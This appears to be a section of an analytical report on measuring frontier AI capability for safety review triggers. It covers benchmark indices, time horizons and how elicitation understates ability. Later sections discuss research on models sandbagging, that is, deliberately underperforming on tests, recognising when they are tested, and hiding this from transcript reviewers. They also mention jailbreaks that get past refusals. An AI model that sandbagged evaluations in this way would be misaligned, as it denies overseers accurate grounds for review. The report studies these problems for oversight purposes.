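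Prediction losses are hard to compare between companies even when developers report them honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so according to oaoage only the slopes of their curves are comparable. A common loss limit of 0.75 would therefore correspond to different levels of capability at the two companies. To make the losses comparable, someone would have to test every company's base models on the same text, but companies rarely give outsiders access to those models.

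The third objection depends on what happens at the limit. A developer that has to stop pretraining there has a strong reason to spend its compute on reinforcement learning instead. If the limit only starts a review, the developer gains much less by avoiding it, and less by manipulating the loss figure. The first objection applies either way, so loss would work better as one trigger among several. Anthropic proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

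### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

A benchmark index measures the finished model, including its post-training. A single benchmark cannot do this for long. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, and a typical benchmark goes from too hard to too easy within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method by Ho and colleagues to link benchmarks of different difficulty through the models that have taken more than one of them. It assumes that

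score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 3, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 95%, and a model two units above scores 99.8%. One unit was almost two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, yet this benchmark would hardly distinguish the two models. A harder benchmark would.

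A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the fairly steady rise in capability over time isn't built into the method. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both using one benchmark, WinoGrande. The public index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

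The error bars are wide relative to the pace of progress. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That is a range of about seven points, or six months of progress at 14 points a year. A trigger set at 155 would be inside the interval, so it could reasonably have fired for this model or not. New, difficult benchmarks add to the uncertainty at the top of the scale. Few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates their difficulty.

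The index also reduces many abilities to one number. Claude models tend to do better than their index scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models show the opposite pattern. A model that had become unusually good at virology might have an ordinary index score. The weighting of benchmarks is also partly accidental, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

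Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether four measures of capability show the same pattern in the pace of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests showed clear acceleration, but the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, did not.

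The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not been training for. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change, but the acceleration may still be narrower than the index suggests. Several curves fitted the data almost equally well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate for any of the measures.

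### Anthropic's threshold for the rate of progress

Anthropic uses the pace of AI progress as a threshold. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably in part because of the automation of AI research. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a fuller version to an outside reviewer.

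"Dramatically" means at least doubling the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years did at the old rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the research effort does not always produce twice the progress.

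The new rate must be double what Anthropic would otherwise expect, and double the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release doesn't raise the baseline. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

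Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index to measure the rate. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the method, the company added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to data on about 300 models, most of it from Epoch's public collection. The two datasets overlap too little for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with the public ones.

The results are hard to interpret. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, scored about 161 on the internal index, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the previous rate of just under 16 points a year, the gain would have been less than three points, so Mythos Preview scored more than five points above the trend.

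Anthropic's estimate of how much progress sped up depends on which model starts the new trend. If the trend starts with Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier rate, just short of a doubling. If it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. The 4.3 figure relies almost entirely on the gap between two models.

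Anthropic has revised the threshold twice. It made the first changes on 2 April, days before the release of Mythos Preview. It called them mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that it had changed some parts of this threshold in substance to match its original intent. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research much faster but something else, such as slower growth in compute, kept the overall rate the same or lowered it. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and a steady overall rate might simply continue.

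That reading of the threshold's purpose is reasonable, but it delays the trigger. A company could depend on automated research for most of its progress without crossing the threshold. If growth in compute then recovered, the acceleration would appear all at once. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

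### Why a change of pace is detected late

A single model's score can show that capability has jumped, but not that progress has become faster. Suppose progress had been 15.7 points a year when Mythos Preview reached 161. If its score was a one-off jump and progress then returned to the old pace, a model released two months later would score about 164. If the pace had doubled, the later model would score about 166. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score. After six months, the scores would be about 169 and 177, which are much easier to tell apart. By then, a developer whose pace had doubled would have made as much progress as it previously made in a year.

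Third, the next model could fall back to the old line, at about 158. Mythos Preview would then look more like an outlier, perhaps because its developers used an unusually large training run or because the tests happened to suit it. A developer can't tell these explanations apart until it has results from several more models.

Ho and colleagues measured the delay in detecting an acceleration by simulating benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubles. With moderate noise in the scores, their method detected the change within two to three months if every model was affected. Noise affected the delay much more than the size of the acceleration did. Increasing the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average, while a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

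The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated rate of progress did not change, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If a real doubling had a one-in-ten chance of happening in some period and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real at the average false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence.

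On real data, the method measured an acceleration in April 2024 to 1.95 times the earlier pace, just short of the chosen twofold threshold. A trigger set at double the previous rate would therefore have missed the largest acceleration in the historical record. Epoch AI reports that, measured by METR's time horizon, the acceleration came six months later, in October 2024, and the pace increased by only 40%.

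Anthropic's policy partly reduces the delay because its threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling. Staff could therefore act on a forecast before the scores showed clearly whether a doubling had occurred. They would know about a promising new training method long before it affected several released models, while outsiders would have to wait for those models.

### METR's time horizon

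METR's measure is easier to picture than an index score. It expresses a model's ability as the length of the software tasks it can do, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR collects tasks of many lengths, has people do them to establish the times, and runs each model on them. It then fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for two hours, or that it takes two hours to complete a two-hour task.

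Estimating h precisely requires enough tasks near the model's limit. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, attempts ten tasks that each take a person ten hours, and β is known to be 1. The table shows the horizon for different results, with the standard 95% interval for a success rate from ten attempts.

| Tasks Heron completes | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
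| 5 of 10 | 10 hours | 2.3 to 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 40 hours | 8 to about 390 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No estimate | At least 22 hours, with no upper limit |

METR uses many more tasks of different lengths, so its intervals are narrower for models in the middle of the range. They are still wide at the top, because a model that completes nearly every task could have a horizon slightly beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. If Anthropic or a regulator had set a trigger at 100 hours, it could not tell from eight successes out of ten whether Heron had crossed it.

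The obvious solution is to write longer tasks, but this is slow because someone has to design each task, make it possible to score, and pay skilled people to complete it. Ten human attempts at a month-long task would take most of a year of skilled work. Models have been improving faster than such tasks can be produced. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used a formula relating the index to the time horizon to estimate that the horizon was doubling every four or five months.

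### Are index points equal steps?

A rate-of-progress trigger assumes that a ten-point gain represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. The Celsius scale has it for temperature, since each additional degree is the same increase in heat. Benchmarks, indices and time horizons all measure something related to capability, but the same gain in score may reflect a larger increase in capability at some points on the scale than at others.

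The choice of scale could create a false acceleration. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. Raising e to the power of each number gives a different scale, with values of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Both scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the first, while the later gain is almost three times the earlier one on the second. Benchmark results can show which model is better, but choosing between these scales requires some other basis.

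The Epoch index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises, so each additional unit of capability multiplies the model's odds of success on that benchmark by the same factor. However, equal steps on the index may not be equal changes in what a model can do in the world. Moving from 150 to 160 could matter far more, or far less, for biological weapons than moving from 140 to 150.

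The best evidence for the index is that it predicts a separate measure, METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks that models can do. Ho and colleagues found that index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A ten-point gain on the index therefore tends to multiply task length by a similar factor, wherever on the scale it occurs.

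But the time horizon also has uneven steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model series that improved steadily would have seemed to speed up as it passed through this range and slow down afterwards. A trigger based on the slope could have raised a false alarm at the start, then missed a real acceleration later because its baseline was inflated.

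The problem is less serious for current models, which passed thirty minutes some time ago. Fithian found that difficulty was close to linear outside that range. That may not hold for tasks that take weeks, and Fithian recommends checking the relationship again whenever someone adds longer tasks or builds a new benchmark of this kind.

Some triggers don't need an index with equal steps. If a developer promises a review when a model first scores 160, the index only has to put models in roughly the right order. If the developer promises a review after every ten-point gain, uneven steps will make some reviews too early and others too late. A trigger based on a doubling in the rate of progress is the most demanding of the three, because the steps have to be equal over the whole baseline period as well as the recent one.

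### When models outgrow the tests

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its capabilities quickly rather than measure its time horizon precisely. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not establish a limit and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

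METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which results to pursue. METR also knew the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of information consistent with METR's view. The conclusion was sensible, but it depended more on judgement than one based on a horizon estimate with a narrow interval would have. Assuming that progress is on trend is also least useful for finding out whether the trend has changed.

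By September, METR was relying mainly on evidence from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of the company's staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. The benchmarks covered much more than METR could have tested in that time, but Anthropic chose and ran them.

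On 23 September, METR concluded that the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR (2026) based this primarily on one of its own tasks, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. It thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but was uncertain. This conclusion became public on 9 November, almost seven weeks after METR reached it.

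In its deeper assessment of Anthropic in October, METR looked for acceleration directly, using internal evidence about how the company does its research. This approach requires neither a wait for several new models nor harder tests. However, METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to interpret it as a whole.

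## Why dangerous-capability tests can understate what a model can do

Prediction loss, benchmark indices and task length all measure general ability. To find out whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power company, a developer needs dangerous-capability evaluations. These tests tend to understate what a model can do, because a model that has the ability may still fail if it lacks the right prompt, tool or amount of time. Completing a task usually does show that the model can do it, so a score is best read as a lower bound.

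*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers in the set-up being tested, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't, because the prompt then supplies the skill. A tester can prove that a model possesses a capability by finding one prompt that works, but would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to prove that it doesn't.

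### How a low score delays the review

Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, crosses its capability threshold at 50 tasks out of 100, and its developer starts a review at 40. Suppose the tests draw out only a fraction e of the score that a determined user could achieve. The review then starts when

achievable score = 40 ÷ e

If e is 0.9, the review starts when users could already score 44. If e is 0.8, it starts at 50, which leaves no safety margin. If e is 0.7, it starts at 57. Because the achievable score rises by three points a month, a developer with an e of 0.7 would start the review almost six months later than a perfect tester, and more than two months after Heron crossed the threshold.

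Several small losses can lower a score as much as one large loss. Three losses of 10% each leave 73% of the achievable score, which is low enough to make Heron's trigger late. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a similar example in which nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance but together preserve 63%. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, and in practice a good setting can partly make up for a bad one.

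### What testers miss

The most obvious cause is that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refused question scores zero even if the model could have answered it correctly. If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 virology questions but refuses half of the 100, it scores about 30. Someone who gets past the refusals with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safety training) or by fine-tuning the model can get the other 30 or so correct answers.

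*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. Google's published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could remove those safeguards by fine-tuning the model on any data they chose. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", but the model still refused requests. OpenAI did better with o1, publishing results with and without safeguards.

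The wording of a prompt also affects performance even when the model is willing to answer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Missing tools can matter more than wording. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found that better elicitation made much more difference than a newer version of the model on some tool-use tasks.

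Testers who allow a model only a few attempts can miss abilities that it shows only some of the time. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10), but a tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure. Even ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. Repeated attempts are most useful to an attacker who can tell at once which one worked, as a hacker can. They are less useful for growing a pathogen, because each failed attempt may take weeks.

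Finding the right tools and settings takes time, which testers often don't have. In 2024, METR had about ten days with OpenAI's early o1 models and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had already raised scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Outside testers are less able to correct for these problems. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), mostly tested models through an online interface with the safeguards on. Testers with only this access cannot produce a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or check whether retraining would reveal more capability.

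The test may also be a poor substitute for the real threat. Nobody can ask a model to help with an actual attack, so testers choose a safer task that resembles part of one, measure performance on it, and extrapolate. The essay *when does capability elicitation bound risk* warns that a model's best strategy may be hard for humans to guess. In RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A test built around how people work could leave out the model's best approach.

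### An elicitation protocol, step by step

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required staff to test models with the resources a realistic attacker would have. Staff had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, so they tested versions without safety training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

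For a test of how well a model can work on its own, a protocol that aims at this standard might go as follows:

1. Testers prepare a version of the model that rarely refuses. They give it their best scaffold, with a command line, room to reason and a way to keep track of long tasks.
2. They divide the tasks into a development set, which they can practise on, and a test set, which they save for the end.
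3. They set a computing budget for each task, worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do it.
4. They run the development tasks, read the transcripts and work out why the model failed.
5. They fix what they can and repeat the previous step. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the five most important and new types keep appearing.
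6. They run the test set and correct for any failures that had nothing to do with the model's ability.
7. They look for suspicious patterns. If the model often fails easy tasks, elicitation may be poor. If it does much better on the development set than on the test set, they may have tuned the set-up too closely to the tasks they practised on.
8. They write a report that explains the failures and says whether they know of any easy way to raise the score. Ideally, another team then tries to beat it.

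The fourth step requires the most judgement. Some failures are spurious, such as when the model refuses, the software crashes, or a bug cuts off the instructions. Testers can fix each of these with a single change that works for all tasks. Other failures reflect a real limit, such as a misunderstanding of a difficult technical concept. Some failures fall in between, because testers could easily fix them on one task, but only in a way that might make the model worse at others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but an agent told to hurry will make more mistakes on other tasks.

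These judgements can determine whether a review happens. Suppose a score of 40 or more triggers a review, and a model passes 34 of 100 test tasks. The testers conclude that eight of its 66 failures were spurious. If they count those eight as successes, which is the cautious choice, the score rises to 42 and triggers a review. Otherwise it stays at 34 and there is no review. An outsider who sees only the final score cannot tell which choice the testers made, so a proper check requires access to the transcripts.

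Anthropic's standard also had to account for the months after the test, when a customer might fine-tune the model or a thief might improve a stolen copy. The company left a margin for such improvements but acknowledged that their effect was very difficult to estimate. It considered only methods available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information, although a government or a rival AI company could do more.

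### Elicitation in practice

Anthropic has under-elicited a model's capabilities at least once. The company had said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had helped with the October 2024 version of the policy, then gave what they called a more precise account. They said there had been "significant under-elicitation", but the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have made it reach them.

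This defence is reasonable, but it holds only while models are weak. If Heron's tests draw out 70% of what users can achieve, a measured score of 10 means an achievable score of 14, and the error doesn't affect whether a review starts. But a measured score of 38 means an achievable score of 54, so the model would be over the threshold and no review would start. A developer whose poor elicitation has had no consequences for several generations of models could easily keep using the same methods on the first model where they matter.

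Company policies give outsiders little help in judging whether the methods are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring policy on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% for setting an acceptable level of risk and turning it into measurable thresholds.

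The ratings measure what companies have promised in writing, so a company with a low score may still test its models well. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important actions. Readers therefore often have no firm commitment to help them judge whether a reassuring result came from a weak model or a weak test.

Academic research is a poor substitute for company testing because it tends to test models that lag behind the best public ones. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. For the papers they could score, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the models tested with the best public model at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is about nine months of progress at the recent pace of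 14 points a year, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

That figure may be too high. Only 18% of the papers available in full text gave a testing date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date for most of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. That gap may also be smaller because researchers who report their dates are more careful in general and choose newer models.

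Only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. They did not repeat the experiments with newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change. Still, a regulator searching this literature for signs that a model below a compute threshold was dangerous would often be reading about an older model in an unknown set-up.

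### Recovering capabilities that researchers have hidden

Testers normally cannot tell how much of a model's capability they have missed. Researchers get around this by hiding a capability they know a model has, then measuring how much of it an elicitation method recovers.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion parameters to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability of these "password-locked" models without using the password, on tasks that included writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

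Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

The method was much less reliable without good demonstrations. When a weaker model produced the demonstrations, the locked model often performed well below its hidden ability, no matter how many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions of such a test. The problem will get worse if models surpass the people who write the demonstrations.

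Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to mark answers right or wrong. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding but did worse in mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model so poor at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct solution, so training had few correct solutions to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a blue team tried to identify those two. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

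The blue team did no better than random guessing, which would typically get two or three of the five models right. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then judged one model correctly and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

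Elicitation worked better than detection. Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, though Taylor and colleagues established this for one of them only after the contest. That model underperformed on a single set of hacking exercises, and the blue team ran out of time before it could set up training for tasks that involve tools. Training on a task other than the one being tested was not a reliable substitute, because it could miss a model that underperformed only on certain tasks.

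A developer with a review trigger needs an accurate score more than it needs to know whether a model deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend, as a precaution, that developers train the model on the same kind of task as the test, even though this is an unreliable way to detect sandbagging.

Newer results are less reassuring about fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of recovering correct answers from four open models prompted to do badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no elicitation, five worked examples in the prompt, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, and a new method. The new method finds the attention heads (components that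 move information between parts of a text) whose connections weaken most when the model underperforms, and trains adjustments only to those heads.

| Model | No elicitation | Five examples | Fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 74% | 77% |

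No method worked best for every model. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better for Qwen than any other method shown here, but it made Mistral perform worse. Fine-tuning results could also vary greatly between runs, so a tester who tried it once might have got an unusually poor result.

Niyigaba and colleagues also used locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). One password-locked version of Mistral answered 18% of questions correctly after fine-tuning of all its weights, 51% with five examples in the prompt and 52% with the new method. Another version had been through circuit-breaking, training that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen topics. It answered 28% correctly with the examples, 29% after full fine-tuning and 39% with the new method.

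Prompting therefore beat fine-tuning on some of these models, whereas Taylor and colleagues had found prompting unreliable and training effective. It is sensible to try several methods and count the highest score, but this doesn't guarantee that the test will reveal everything the model can do. All these experiments also use capabilities that researchers hid deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to elicit, and Taylor and colleagues add that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might resist elicitation.

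### Models that recognise a test

Some models already have the skills that sandbagging requires. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being tested, behave differently when they are, and lower their performance to match a weaker system. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being instructed to. Those experiments show that a model could sandbag a dangerous-capability test, but because they used artificial scenarios, they don't establish how often this happens.

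One possible check comes from clinical psychology, where doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient is faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the principle. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will do about as well as chance, so someone who does much worse must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and 12 or fewer only about once in a thousand tests.

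In experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, Llama and GPT-OSS both underperformed. Llama's score of 17% is suspicious because guessing would give 25%, but GPT-OSS's 47% looks like the true score of a mediocre model. *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. This need not push their scores below chance, so an ordinary score does not rule out sandbagging.

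*When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes other evidence that a model is probably not sandbagging. The model may be unable to come up with the strategy, its scores may continue the trend from earlier models, or it may do well on easy questions and gradually worse on harder ones. The essay also argues that sandbagging is difficult to sustain, because underperforming on a few important tasks produces an odd pattern of scores, and training is more likely to remove the behavior if the model underperforms on many tasks. This is more reassuring for skills with a predictable pattern, such as coding, than for skills where nobody knows how good the model should be.

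Testers can also read what a model writes while it works, but a transcript with no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that the model isn't doing it. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the blue team found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of one of the two sandbagging models. The red team had trained that model directly to underperform, so it did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that plans its underperformance in writing might be easier to catch, but Taylor and colleagues note that future systems may not need written reasoning to decide when to sandbag.

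### How much effort is enough?

Anthropic's 2025 policy asked testers to match a realistic attacker. The argument for this is that it replaces a vague worry with a comparison of labour and skill between testers and attackers. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model and are probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists are unlikely to. When someone publishes a better method, the team can repeat the test with it.

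The comparison holds only while the model stays on secure servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can work on the model for as long as they like, and no test team can replicate the efforts of the whole research community.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving extra help to the red teams that try to break a model's safeguards, such as full knowledge of how those safeguards work, because an attacker may put in much more effort than Google DeepMind's own testers. The same reasoning applies to capability tests, since in both cases the developer is reassured when its own people fail. In a capability test, the extra help could be a set of expert demonstrations that few attackers could produce. However, more testing takes longer and raises more false alarms.

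Another approach is to accept that elicitation will be incomplete and add a safety margin. Bowen and colleagues argue that even testing a model without safeguards only approximates the worst case, because testers can't be sure they have drawn out its full ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. One objection is that a developer can't choose the right margin unless it knows how much its testers miss.

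Locked models offer a way to estimate this. A developer could hide a known capability in a copy of its own model and ask its usual test team to recover it, without the password and within the usual deadline. If the team recovered 80% of the hidden performance, e would be about 0.8, and Heron's trigger would have to be no higher than 0.8 × 50 = 40. That leaves no time for the review itself, and a real hidden capability might be harder to recover than an artificial one, so the trigger should be lower still. (How large margins need to be in practice is a matter for a later section.)

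When the main danger is a person misusing a model on secure servers, it seems sufficient for testers to elicit the model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could. That standard does not address a model that deliberately underperforms. *when does capability elicitation bound risk* treats these as separate problems, because a team can be better at elicitation than every likely attacker and still get a misleading score from a model that underperforms. For such a model, developers need training-based elicitation, a safety margin for capabilities the tests miss, or both.

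### When tests overstate ability

Thorough elicitation can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because training on a demonstration may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, one of the honest models gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions after training on a single example. The model that underperformed on hacking exercises gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from the password. In noughts and crosses, training brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same moves and the demonstration contained a winning sequence.

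Scores can also be too high without any special training, for example because a task's solution leaked into the training data. A tester who counts the best of 100 attempts assumes that an attacker could recognise the best one, which a novice often can't. Answering every virology question correctly doesn't show that a model can guide an amateur through weeks of laboratory work.

A developer can check a suspiciously high score by writing new tasks, or by running a trial in which novices attempt part of the work with the model's help. It also has a motive to check, because the high score may be holding up a release. A score that is too low lets the release go ahead, so the developer has much less reason to question it.

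## Capability gains without a new large training run

Even an accurate test result goes out of date. The score of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, rose from 22 to 55 in seven months without a new large training run. How soon a completed review stops being reliable depends on how large such gains are in real models and who can produce them.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

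Improvements of different kinds are hard to compare, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean much more or much less than ten on a coding test. One solution is to measure each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. If giving a model a web browser helps it as much as training it with five times the compute, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

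Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the measure and calculated it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure it again with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would give the same higher performance without the enhancement.
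4. Divide C′ by C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses results from other papers, not new experiments, to estimate how much more training compute would give the same improvement as each technique. Those results often gave only a lower bound. For example, a small GPT-3 model outperformed the largest one on a mathematics test when a second model, called a verifier, picked its best answer. The largest model had taken about 26 times as much training compute, so matching the verifier's improvement would take more than 26 times the small model's training compute.

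| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
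| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute.

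Some of these figures are too high. The estimate for step-by-step thinking compares two models from a series whose largest member had too little training data for its size. A better-trained large model would have gained more from its extra compute, which would have lowered the estimate. When Davidson and colleagues used a different series, they got much lower estimates. Researchers also tend to publish results from the tests where their technique does best. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for that task, which probably explains much of the 3,900 figure.

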